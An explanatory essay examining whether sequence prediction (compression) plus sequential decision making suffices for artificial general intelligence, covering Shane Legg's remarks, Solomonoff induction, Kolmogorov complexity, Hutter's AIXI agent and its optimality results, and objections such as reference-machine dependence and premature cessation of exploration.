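# Are compression and sequential decision making together enough for artificial general intelligence?

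## What does the claim say, and in what sense could it be true?

In the October 2023 podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, told Dwarkesh Patel that a superb sequence predictor would already solve much of the problem of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said a powerful general agent is then "just sort of another step", in which engineers add a search through possible courses of action and a reward signal that scores how well things are going.

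Legg was loosely restating a theory that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had worked out some two decades earlier. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) traces it to two older bodies of work. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict, which averages over every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. In the 1950s Richard Bellman worked on sequential decision making, the problem of choosing a series of actions when each one affects later observations, choices and rewards. Hutter joined the two in an ideal agent called AIXI. In 2023 Legg added the example of large language models, which he called incredibly good sequence predictors that compress the world. A little mathematics explains why he could use "predict" and "compress" almost interchangeably.

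### Prediction and compression

A sequence predictor assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, given all the symbols so far. The usual score is *log loss*, which is $-\log_2 p$ for each symbol, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that appeared. The loss is near zero when $p$ is near 1 and grows as $p$ falls, so a confident wrong prediction gets a large loss.

On the sequence A, A, B, a predictor that always gives A a probability of 3/4 has a log loss of $-\log_2(3/4) \approx 0.415$ bits for each A and $-\log_2(1/4) = 2$ bits for the B, or 2.83 bits in total. A predictor that gives each letter a probability of 1/2 does slightly worse, losing one bit per letter, or 3 bits in total. A third predictor that gives A a probability of 0.99 would make the same best guesses as the first, but it would lose 6.64 bits on the B alone. Counting correct guesses would miss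 this difference because, unlike log loss, it ignores how much probability the predictor gave each letter.

The loss is measured in bits because it is equal, or very nearly equal, to the length of a compressed file. *Lossless compression* encodes data in fewer bits so that the original can be recovered exactly, and *arithmetic coding* turns any sequence predictor into a lossless compressor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Sender and receiver hold the same predictor and start from the interval between 0 and 1. For each symbol, the sender divides the current interval in proportion to the predicted probabilities and keeps the piece for the symbol that occurred. With the 3/4 predictor, the first A leaves the interval from 0 to 0.75, the second A leaves 0 to 0.5625, and the B leaves the top quarter of that, from about 0.422 to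 0.5625. The width of this final interval is 9/64, the product of the three probabilities. The sender then transmits just enough binary digits to specify a number inside it (0111 will do). The receiver divides the interval in the same way, sees which piece the number falls in at each step, and reads off A, A, B.

Each extra binary digit halves the region that a number can lie in, so an interval of width $P$ takes about $-\log_2 P$ digits, which is the predictor's total log loss. *Compressing streams* (Murray, 2010) gives the bound as less than 2 bits above the total log loss for the whole file, not for each symbol. That overhead still matters for a three-letter message. The 3/4 predictor needs four digits here, while the fair-coin predictor needs only three because its interval falls exactly on a binary boundary. For a million letters of which three quarters are A, the overhead is negligible,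 and the 3/4 predictor needs about 811,000 bits while the fair-coin predictor needs a million.

The conversion also runs backwards. Given a compressor, one can compress the past followed by each possible next symbol, and treat a symbol as more probable the less it lengthens the file:

$$\text{probability of } x \;\propto\; 2^{\,\ell(\text{past})\,-\,\ell(\text{past followed by }x)}$$

where $\ell$ is the compressed length in bits. A continuation that adds one bit counts as four times as likely as one that adds three. Even gzip, the everyday file compressor, becomes a (crude) text predictor this way.

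So a predictor with lower log loss is a better compressor, and vice versa. No compressor shortens every file, because there are too few short codes for all of them. The 3/4 predictor, for example, would have needed 4.4 bits for A, B, B, while the coin would have needed 3. A predictor saves bits only when it suits the data it meets. The receiver must also have the predictor, so its size counts too. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, compressed a one-megabyte file of news text with a small language model and easily beat the standard tools, but not once he included the 600 megabytes of the model itself.

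During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. This training minimises average log loss, so Delétang and colleagues describe it as training for maximum compression, even if nobody ever uses the model to compress a file. In 1999, before such models existed, Mahoney proposed accurate prediction of the next character as the test of AI, because doing it very well requires understanding what the text means (recounted in Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026, *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*).

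### Why a predictor does not choose

A playground slide, an example from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), illustrates the terms of sequential decision making. The child is the *agent* and the playground is its *environment*. In each cycle, the agent takes an *action*, either resting or climbing, and the environment returns an *observation* and a numerical *reward*. Legg and Hutter leave the observation blank, but it could be "at the bottom" or "at the top". Resting at the bottom brings a small reward and climbing brings none, but a child at the top slides down in the next cycle whatever it does and receives a large reward. A *policy*, such as "always rest", is a rule that takes the history so far and gives the next action.

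Climbing earns 0 in the first cycle, and the ride down earns 16 in the second. Resting through the same two cycles earns 2 and then 1, so it is the worse choice. An agent that looks only at the next reward will still rest forever, because 2 is more than 0. An agent that looks two cycles ahead compares 16 with 3 and climbs. Looking ahead like this is *planning*, which means using a model to work out the consequences of possible actions before taking one.

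A pure sequence predictor watching a child in the playground who always rests will, within a few cycles, give "rest" a probability close to 1. Its log loss falls almost to zero and it compresses the record of the afternoon to almost nothing, yet it has no information about what happens at the top. A planner would need it to predict what would happen *if* the child climbed, which is a different kind of question from what the child will do next.

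Good answers to that question still don't determine which action to take. Suppose the ride down hurts, so that its reward is −16. The child's body would move just as before, and the best predictions of its movements would be the same, but the right action would now be to stay put. A model that also predicts rewards can list what each course of action would bring, but a further procedure must search the list and choose the action with the largest reward. Hutter draws this distinction in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*: "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it."

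How much work remains depends on the problem. In his 2009 paper, Hutter contrasts deciding whether to take an umbrella with deciding how to treat a patient. Taking an umbrella does not change the weather, so each day's choice can be made on its own, using a forecast and a table of losses. A treatment changes the patient, which affects every later observation and choice. Hutter calls the analysis of such cases "immensely more involved". Some of the difficulty comes from the number of possible action sequences. With two actions per cycle, there are about a million sequences over twenty cycles, and most real problems offer more actions and last longer. "Just another step" is a fair description of decision making in AIXI's formula, where computation is unlimited and the search covers every possibility. For a machine with limited computing power, decision making may be the harder half.

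One way round this is to train a predictor on the records of people who act well and have it output whichever action it expects next. It will then behave like an agent, but the people in the records made the choices. Legg made a similar point in the 2023 interview when he said that the language models of the day were mimicking human ingenuity and would need search to go truly beyond their training data.

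### What would count as AGI

Whether compression and sequential decision making are enough depends on what counts as AGI. Legg defines it as a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do, possibly more. He told Patel that no single test could establish this. He would want a broad suite of tests with human scores for comparison, and would then have people deliberately search for something that humans can typically do and the machine cannot. If they tried hard and found nothing, he would consider the machine an AGI "for all practical purposes". The Decoder's article *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he later began calling this level "minimal AGI". He reserved "full AGI" for the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. His later version of the test gives the searchers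 months and complete access to the system.

This target is more modest than Legg's original one. In 2007 Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which included every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. They were not sure that humans would score especially well on this measure, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. Legg told Patel that he had moved towards using humans as the standard partly because the mathematical measure depends on which computer is used to define simplicity, and nobody had found a principled way to choose one. Under his present definition, an agent could fail in exotic simulated worlds and still be an AGI.

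### Three claims in one sentence

"Prediction and planning are enough for general intelligence" can mean that the two together are what intelligence *is*, that they suffice in principle for an agent with unlimited computation, or that they suffice in practice for a system that someone can build with the computation and data available. An argument for one of these claims often does not support the others.

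People who treat the claim as a definition usually drop the planning and equate intelligence with compression alone. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes the Hutter Prize, an award for compressing a file of Wikipedia text, as resting on the idea that the ability to compress is equivalent to intelligence. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the AI researcher Jack Rae argued in a 2023 talk, "Compression for AGI", that the two are synonyms. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) reject the closely related view that compression is the same as understanding. Kepler compressed two decades of planetary observations into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the observations by rewriting them in shorthand, without understanding the planets any better. On their account, understanding a domain means having a mental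 model of how its parts fit together. Such a model makes the domain predictable, and compression follows as a by-product.

A defender can correctly reply that the shorthand is a much worse compression than Kepler's, so the disagreement is partly one of degree. It is harder to explain why Legg and Hutter do not hold the definitional view either. They define intelligence by results and say that they do not care what an agent looks like inside. A vast table of stored answers that somehow succeeded everywhere would count as intelligent under their definition, even though it compresses nothing. They also reported, without answering it, the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general AI, and added that a young child's knowledge of how to get around in the world would be of little help in compressing an encyclopedia. Cases like these, where compression or competence occurs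 without the other, are the evidence needed to judge a definition. An experiment showing that the two usually occur together would support the weaker claim that compression is a useful measure of intelligence.

The claim that compression and sequential decision making are enough in principle is mathematical, so no benchmark result counts for or against it. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) offers "strong arguments" that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and says its major drawback is that no computer can run it. In 2009 he wrote that the theory solves all the conceptual problems and leaves "only" computational ones (the quotation marks are his), although he conceded in the same paper that a convincing notion of optimality for AIXI was still lacking. Theorems count in favour of the claim, while an environment in which the ideal agent provably does badly,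 or a hidden assumption on which the proof depends, would count against it.

Legg's 2023 remark moves from a theoretical claim to a practical one. He describes what AIXI does, infers that "some approximation" of its predictor would take builders most of the way to general intelligence, and then points to language models as that approximation. Each step needs its own support. Experiments can help test the practical claim by examining whether systems that compress better are also more capable, whether a model trained only to predict is accurate enough to plan with, and whether adding search and reward produces broad competence or only skill at tasks with a clear score. The practical claim could be false even if the theory is right, because a usable approximation might require too much computation. It could also be true even if the theory fails in some environments, as long as people never have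 to deal with them.

The practical claim needs a test, set in advance, that it could fail. Legg said in the interview that language models lack the fast, specific memory that lets a person hear a name and recall it the next day, and that the remedy would probably be architectural. One could always deny that such a memory is a third ingredient, since remembering the name would improve the prediction of tomorrow's conversation, and a superb predictor would therefore already have the memory. But the same argument applies to any missing ability, so accepting it would make the claim empty. It is fairer to judge the claim by what builders have to do. The claim gains support if more training on log loss, together with more planning and reward, produces the ability, and loses support if builders have to design and add a separate mechanism, even though an ideal predictor would not have needed one.

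## Why would ideal prediction plus planning be enough in theory?

An agent that knew exactly how its environment worked, and had unlimited computing power, would only need to plan. Hutter says in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that sequential decision theory already covers this case. But an agent rarely knows its environment in advance, so Hutter proposes replacing the missing knowledge with Solomonoff's ideal predictor and planning as though its predictions were true.

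Solomonoff proved that the predictor's predictions come to match the true probabilities for any data source whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Hutter proved part of the next step, that good predictions lead to good actions. The last step, that good actions amount to general intelligence, depends on how general intelligence is defined.

### Program length as a measure of simplicity

Two rules can fit the same data but give different predictions. Legg and Hutter use the example of 2, 4, 6, 8, a sequence like those in intelligence tests. The obvious rule is $2k$, which gives 10 as the next number. The rule $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits equally well but gives 58. People answer 10 because the first rule is simpler. Building that preference into a predictor requires a measure of simplicity that applies to any rule.

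*Kolmogorov complexity* is such a measure. Choose a universal computer $U$, one that can run any program, and call it the *reference machine*. The complexity of a string $x$ is then the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that makes the machine output $x$:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are $2^{100}$ strings of 100 bits but fewer than $2^{90}$ programs shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these strings has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Switching to another reference machine changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed number of bits.

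A source of data also has a complexity, which can be far lower than that of the data. For the true source $\mu$, this is $K(\mu)$, the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. A program that reproduces a million flips of a fair coin will almost certainly have to be about a million bits long, but the rule "heads and tails each have probability 1/2" needs only a few bits. Hutter assumes that the real world is like the coin, with a great deal of noise on top of fairly simple rules.

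### Solomonoff's predictor

Suppose someone feeds the reference machine a random program, deciding each bit by a coin flip. Any particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff defined the prior probability of a string $x$ as the chance that the machine's output begins with $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

(The star means that the output may continue in any way after $x$.) The probability that the next symbol is 1 is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$. Among programs whose output begins with $x$, this is the share of the total weight held by those that print 1 next.

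This is *Solomonoff induction*. If the program for the polynomial is 20 bits longer than the program for $2k$, it starts with about a millionth of the weight, and the predictor gives 10 a far higher probability than 58. The polynomial still stays in the average, so if 58 then appeared, the program for $2k$ would be ruled out and the polynomial's weight would rise enormously. Hutter sees in this both Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation, and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits.

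### Why the errors run out

Solomonoff published a guarantee for this method 14 years after the method itself, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. For a sequence of 0s and 1s, let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that symbol $t$ is a 0, given everything before it, and let $\xi_t$ be the predictor's probability. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + c$$

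where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the sequences the source might produce and $c$ is a constant that depends on the reference machine. The sum on the left runs forever and the number on the right is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero. Leaving $c$ aside, a source of 1,000 bits allows a total squared error of about 347. The predictor could be wrong by 0.1 on about 34,700 occasions, but over a million symbols the average squared error could not exceed 0.00035.

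One can regroup Solomonoff's sum over programs as a weighted average of every computable source, in which a source of complexity $K(\mu)$ has a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$. If the true source has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the average gives any sequence at least $2^{-1000}$ times the probability that the true source gives it. Taking logarithms of both probabilities shows that the predictor's total log loss is at most 1,000 bits more than that of someone who knew the true probabilities from the beginning, however long the sequence. A sender who first transmitted the program for the source and then compressed the data with it would need the same 1,000 extra bits.

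Every bad prediction uses up part of that allowance. For 0s and 1s, an error of $e$ in the probability adds on average at least $2e^2/\ln 2$ extra bits, or about $2.9e^2$. An allowance of 1,000 bits therefore limits the total squared error to about 347. If the source is deterministic, such as the binary digits of π, the true source has no log loss, so the predictor's total loss is at most $K$ bits. The predictor loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most $K$ times.

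Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, extended the guarantee from two symbols to any finite alphabet. He also bounded the cost of relying on the predictions in cases like the umbrella, where the choice doesn't affect what happens next. If each decision loses between 0 and 1, the predictor's expected total loss $L_\xi$ satisfies

$$L_\xi - L_\mu \;\le\; 2\ln 2\,K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L_\mu \ln 2\,K(\mu)}$$

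where $L_\mu$ is the loss of someone who knows the true probabilities. Suppose that this informed person makes 100,000 mistakes in a million decisions and that the source has 1,000 bits. The ideal predictor then makes at most about 118,000.

The guarantee assumes only that some program computes the source's probabilities. Legg and Hutter point out that there is no evidence that the physical universe violates this condition. But the number of errors the theorem allows grows with the source's complexity, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) claims fast convergence in practice only for sequences that are not too complex. For a source that takes a billion bits to describe, the theorem allows hundreds of millions of serious errors.

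The theorem also applies only to the exact predictor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a learned approximation can be extremely close to the ideal on average and still have a total squared error that grows exponentially with the complexity of the source. This is possible because complex sources have so little weight. A source of 30 bits has about a billionth of the total weight, so an approximation can predict it very badly with little effect on its average score. The paper's bound divides the average gap by the weight of the true source, so a gap of one millionth adds about 1 to the bound for a source of 20 bits and about 1,000 for a source of 30. Real approximations may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

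### The AIXI equation

In cycle $k$, AIXI takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, and its life ends after cycle $m$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

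The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over programs $q$, each of which is a possible environment. It includes only programs that, given the agent's actions, produce every observation and reward so far and then the imagined future being considered. Each program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, as in Solomonoff's prior. The only change is that these programs take actions as input, which gives the planner the "what if" predictions needed in the playground example.

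The square bracket holds the total reward in the imagined future. The sums over observations and rewards to its left alternate with maximisations over actions. Each sum uses the weights to average over what the environment might do. (The weights don't add up to 1, but rescaling them would not change which action is chosen.) Each $\max$ picks the action that leads to the highest average from that point on. The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the action for the present cycle only. Once the environment has responded, the agent eliminates the programs that predicted the response incorrectly and repeats the calculation.

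The agent chooses $a_{k+1}$ after seeing $o_k$ and $r_k$, so the choice of $a_{k+1}$ must come to the right of the sum over $o_k r_k$, where it can depend on the outcome.

Apart from the reference machine and the sets of possible actions and observations, the only remaining choice is how far ahead the agent looks. Hutter (2003) calls this choice the theory's only significant arbitrariness. No computer can evaluate the full equation, but Hutter and others have devised scaled-down versions such as AIXItl and MC-AIXI.

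### How planning produces exploration

For example, an agent might have only two candidate environments left, whose programs are 3 and 5 bits long. Their raw weights are $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-5} = 1/32$, a ratio of four to one, so the agent gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. It can take a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky one, which always gives 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second.

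On the next reward alone, the safe action wins easily, by 0.5 to 0.2. But a single try of the risky action would settle which environment the agent is in. With probability 0.8 it gets 0, and it then plays safe for the remaining $m-1$ steps. With probability 0.2 it gets 1, and it carries on with the risky action to the end. The value of trying the risky action first is

$$0.8 \times 0.5(m-1) + 0.2 \times m = 0.6m - 0.4$$

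With $m$ steps left, playing safe throughout is worth $0.5m$. Exploring is worth the same at $m = 4$ and more when $m$ is larger, so the agent explores whenever more than four steps remain. With five steps left, exploring is worth 2.6 and playing safe 2.5. With a hundred left, the values are 59.6 and 50. Each safe step taken before the experiment lowers the total by 0.1, because it leaves less time to use the result.

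All of this value comes from the equation's alternation between observation and maximisation. If the agent had to choose all its actions in advance, each "risky" action would be worth 0.2 and each "safe" action 0.5, so the best list would contain no experiments, however long the agent had to live. Exploring is worthwhile only because the agent can respond to what it finds, and the equation allows for this by placing each maximisation after the previous observation.

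Builders of learning agents often add an explicit rule for exploration. For example, Legg and Hutter describe a simple agent that takes a random action 10% of the time. AIXI doesn't need such a rule, and it stops experimenting when the results would come too late to be useful.

A sequence predictor doesn't need to explore, because the next symbol arrives whatever it predicted, and a wrong guess is no more informative than a right one. Hutter contrasts this with searching for the lowest value of an unknown function. Suppose the function has two possible inputs and each value is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The agent tries the first input and gets 2. The second gives 2.5 on average, so an agent that cares only about its next result will choose the first input forever, even though the second has a one in four chance of giving 1. An agent that wants the lowest total over all its remaining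 tries should test the second input if more than three tries remain. Hutter argues that active problems don't reduce to prediction because what the agent learns depends on what it does.

### Intelligence as a single number

So far the theory describes an agent that collects as much expected reward as it can. Whether that makes the agent intelligent depends on the definition. Legg and Hutter based theirs, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, on what they found psychologists' definitions to have in common: an individual dealing with an environment, some notion of success, and an emphasis on learning and adapting to situations that nobody could fully anticipate. They then turned it into a formula:

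$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. The limit on total reward lets Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a discount rate, which would arbitrarily set how far ahead the agent plans. For example, an agent that discounts rewards by 5% per cycle hardly plans beyond 20 cycles.

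The weights determine which kinds of competence count most. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, performs superbly in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter conclude that it scores below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action tends to bring reward after which observation. They consider this ranking correct because Deep Blue is useless outside chess.

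Legg and Hutter justify the preference for simple environments by Occam's razor. In one of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks of each, "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note after a "Yes" and loses it after a "No". Any sensible player is answering "Yes" by the thirteenth note, when the man shoots anyone who does. A player who missed the pattern might survive, but nobody would call that intelligence. Giving such contrived environments little weight keeps them from distorting the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter's best evidence for it is that intelligence tests reward the simplest continuation of a sequence. That supports the weighting as an account of what people mean by intelligence, but it doesn't show that the world is simple.

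AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The measure is a weighted sum of an agent's expected rewards across environments. This equals the agent's expected reward under a weighted average of those environments, which is the quantity AIXI maximises. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent is therefore close to true by construction, and anyone who doubts it has to dispute the definition of intelligence.

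### Memory, reasoning and the other faculties

Legg and Hutter quote a statement signed by 52 experts that includes abilities beyond prediction and planning in intelligence, such as reasoning, abstract thought, grasping complex ideas and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent without one of these abilities would succeed in fewer environments. A high score under their definition therefore implies these abilities, so the definition doesn't need to name them.

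Hutter's 2012 survey considers how AIXI would have each faculty of intelligence. Some are built into its equation. AIXI plans by alternating between maximising and averaging, and its memory is the complete record of past actions, observations and rewards. Its knowledge of the world consists of the short programs that fit this record. Logical reasoning is not built in, but Hutter expects AIXI to learn it if it helps collect reward. AIXI would also have to learn vision and language from scratch. Hutter expects it to be creative too, because creative people tend to succeed, but says that nobody has yet formalised or proved this.

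His most detailed case is learning from a teacher. Suppose the teacher shows AIXI many chess positions paired with good moves, then shows a position alone and rewards a good reply. The short programs that account for the examples must already contain the relation between positions and moves. AIXI then only has to learn that it should supply the missing move, which takes a few bits of information from the rewards. Without examples, it would have to learn the whole relation from the rewards, which provide at most one bit per cycle if each is 1 or 0. A relation of 10,000 bits would need at least 10,000 cycles, and probably many more, since early successes are rare. This is a sketch of an argument, but it shows an ability arising that nobody designed in.

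If an ability raises expected reward, the agent with the highest expected reward will behave as though it had that ability. The general form of this reasoning is sound, but Hutter says most of the particular claims remain unproved. The reasoning is least useful for explaining abilities whose purpose is to save effort. People need to recall the right memory at the right moment because they can't go through their entire lives before each decision, whereas AIXI goes through its entire history every cycle. Hutter concedes that no one has explored how separate short-term and long-term memories would emerge from such a design, and an agent with unlimited computing power may have no use for them.

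### What Hutter proved about the actions

Solomonoff's guarantee covers only what the agent goes on to observe, so it does not carry over directly to action. In the two environments described earlier, an agent that never looks more than three steps ahead values exploring at 1.4 and safety at 1.5, so it plays safe forever. It correctly predicts a reward of 0.5 every time, but it never finds out whether the better action was available. Hutter noted that the predictions must also become accurate for the actions the agent does not take.

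Learning to act can also be much harder than learning to predict. Hutter considers environments where only one of a great many actions earns a reward, as with a combination lock. Identifying one combination out of a million takes about 20 bits, so a predictor that repeatedly watched someone else open the lock would have to learn only about 20 bits. An agent working alone may make 999,999 wrong attempts first. For a combination of $K$ bits, the number of wrong attempts grows like $2^{K}$, while the information the predictor must learn grows like $K$. Hutter does not consider this a flaw in AIXI, because no unbiased agent could do better. He adds that the agent needs far fewer attempts if it has already seen the combination in any form, such as on a slip of paper.

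Some mistakes are also permanent. Hutter describes two environments in which the agent's first action leads either to a reward of 1 in every later cycle (heaven) or to no reward ever again (hell). The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other, so any first action is a permanent mistake in one of them. No agent, including AIXI, can therefore approach the best possible reward in every computable environment.

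AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves this in a few lines. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average reward than AIXI, but AIXI's average is the highest possible. The same argument shows that if another policy does better in some environments and worse in others, its weighted gains can't exceed its weighted losses. With 100 steps to go in the example above, an agent that always plays safe gains 0.5 over the explorer in the first environment and loses 50 in the second. After weighting, that is a gain of 0.4 against a loss of 10. Pareto optimality is a modest achievement, however, because the proof works for any set of environments and any positive weights. Hutter calls it a necessary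 condition for an optimal agent.

The stronger result concerns *self-optimising* policies, those whose average reward per cycle approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter fixes a class of environments and builds an agent like AIXI that averages over that class alone. If some policy is self-optimising in every environment in the class, then so is this agent. The proof again uses the weighted average. The agent's average shortfall is no larger than the successful policy's, and when that average is small enough, the shortfall in any one environment must also be small. In the two-environment example, the explorer falls short by 0.5 once in the first environment and by nothing in the second, so its loss per cycle approaches zero as $m$ grows.

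The classes that qualify include prediction and classification tasks, repeated games, and *ergodic Markov decision processes*, in which the present state contains all the information relevant to the future and the agent can always recover from its mistakes. The class of all computable environments does not qualify, because it includes environments where one action leads permanently to high reward ("heaven") and another to low reward ("hell"), and the agent can't know beforehand which is which.

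Hutter most wanted to prove that no program can learn or solve problems significantly faster than AIXI, with speed measured in cycles of interaction. In his two-page summary, *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, he called this a conjecture. In 2003 he stated it as a numbered claim titled "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal". By 2012 he considered the theory of prediction "essentially closed" for environments that do not react to the predictor, but he still wrote only that AIXI was "likely" optimal in stronger senses than those he had proved.

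## Which objections apply even to the ideal agent?

Three years after that survey, Hutter co-wrote a paper showing that most of his optimality results for AIXI are trivial or depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, the computer on which AIXI measures the length of programs.

The choice of universal Turing machine barely affects a predictor. If one machine can simulate another with a 7-bit translation program, using the first instead of the second adds at most about 7 bits to the log loss of Solomonoff's predictor over its whole life. AIXI has no such protection. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a change of machine that adds only a few bits to a predictor's loss but can make the agent behave badly forever.

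### A reference machine that frightens the agent

For any simple policy, such as "always rest" in the playground, Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual average over environments as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever does anything else, its reward drops to 0 permanently. This environment is one of those AIXI averages over, so one can design a reference machine on which the environment's program is very short. With that machine, AIXI starts out assigning a probability close to 1 to being in this environment.

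Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the threatening environment has 99% of the weight. Departing from the policy then yields an average reward of at most 0.01 per cycle, even if every other environment gives the maximum. So AIXI keeps resting as long as it expects a higher reward from resting. The threatening environment's weight stays at 99% during this time, because that environment predicts the same observations and rewards as the usual average does. Only departing from the policy could show that the threat was empty, and AIXI never does so. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*.

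This problem can ruin even a plain prediction task. If AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI will keep getting a third of them right, even though tossing a coin would get half. AIXI is vulnerable because it plans ahead. An agent that cared only about its next reward would avoid the problem, because no later punishment could deter it.

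The dogmatic machine is much harder to exclude as contrived than another machine Leike and Hutter describe, which makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions for its whole life of $m$ cycles. That machine is easy to reject because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. The dogmatic machine, for a threshold of 0.01, needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate an ordinary machine. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary machine needs little beyond a description of the policy and the threshold.

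The freedom to choose a reference machine also undermines Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which weights environments by program length. For any version of AIXI, some reference machine gives almost all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to the minimum reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. On that machine, AIXI scores close to 0 and agents that take a different first action score close to 1. On another machine, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

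Pareto optimality does not depend on the machine, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy has it. Whenever a rival policy departs from a given one, some computable environment rewards the given policy forever from that point and punishes the rival. No rival can therefore do at least as well everywhere. They conclude that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". What does remain, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) put it in *From AGI to ASI*, is that no agent has a higher expected reward when the average uses AIXI's own prior. (Legg and Hutter are both among that report's authors.)

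A principled way of choosing the machine would answer the objection. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find a natural weighting of machines, based on how easily they imitate one another, but found that no stable weighting exists. Another option is to accept only machines that are easy to translate to and from some standard machine, but this leaves open which machine should be the standard.

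Legg's answer is to stop looking for a neutral choice, in line with his move to a human standard for AGI. He told Patel that one could set the machine to emphasise the kinds of environments people live in. This deals with the dogmatic prior, because departing from routine rarely leads to permanent disaster in ordinary life, and a prior fitted to ordinary life would give that threat little weight. It also makes the theory somewhat less general, because whoever sets the machine must already know something about the human world, and neither the prediction nor the planning in AIXI's equation supplies that knowledge.

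In practice, training data could fill the role of the reference machine, much as a large body of text does in pretraining. Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. The objection is therefore serious for the claim that prediction and planning suffice in principle, but weaker for the claim about systems that people can build.

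### Exploration that stops too early

AIXI can also fail without a perverse prior. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is *weakly asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every computable environment its average shortfall from the best policy for that environment approaches zero. Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can remain suboptimal under any prior fixed in advance. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), the key to the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

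An environment adapted from their paper shows how this can happen. The action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0, except that after some unknown date ten "downs" in a row unlock a reward of 1 in every later cycle. Testing for this means giving up 5 units of reward. If the agent looks about 1,000 cycles ahead, success would gain it about 495, so the test is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above roughly 1%. Each failed test rules out the dates that have already passed, so the combined weight of the remaining dates shrinks and eventually falls below 1%. AIXI then plays "up" forever. If the true date comes after its last test, AIXI gets half the reward it could have had and never discovers the better option.

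The example in the previous section had a happier result because a single try there settled which environment the agent was in.

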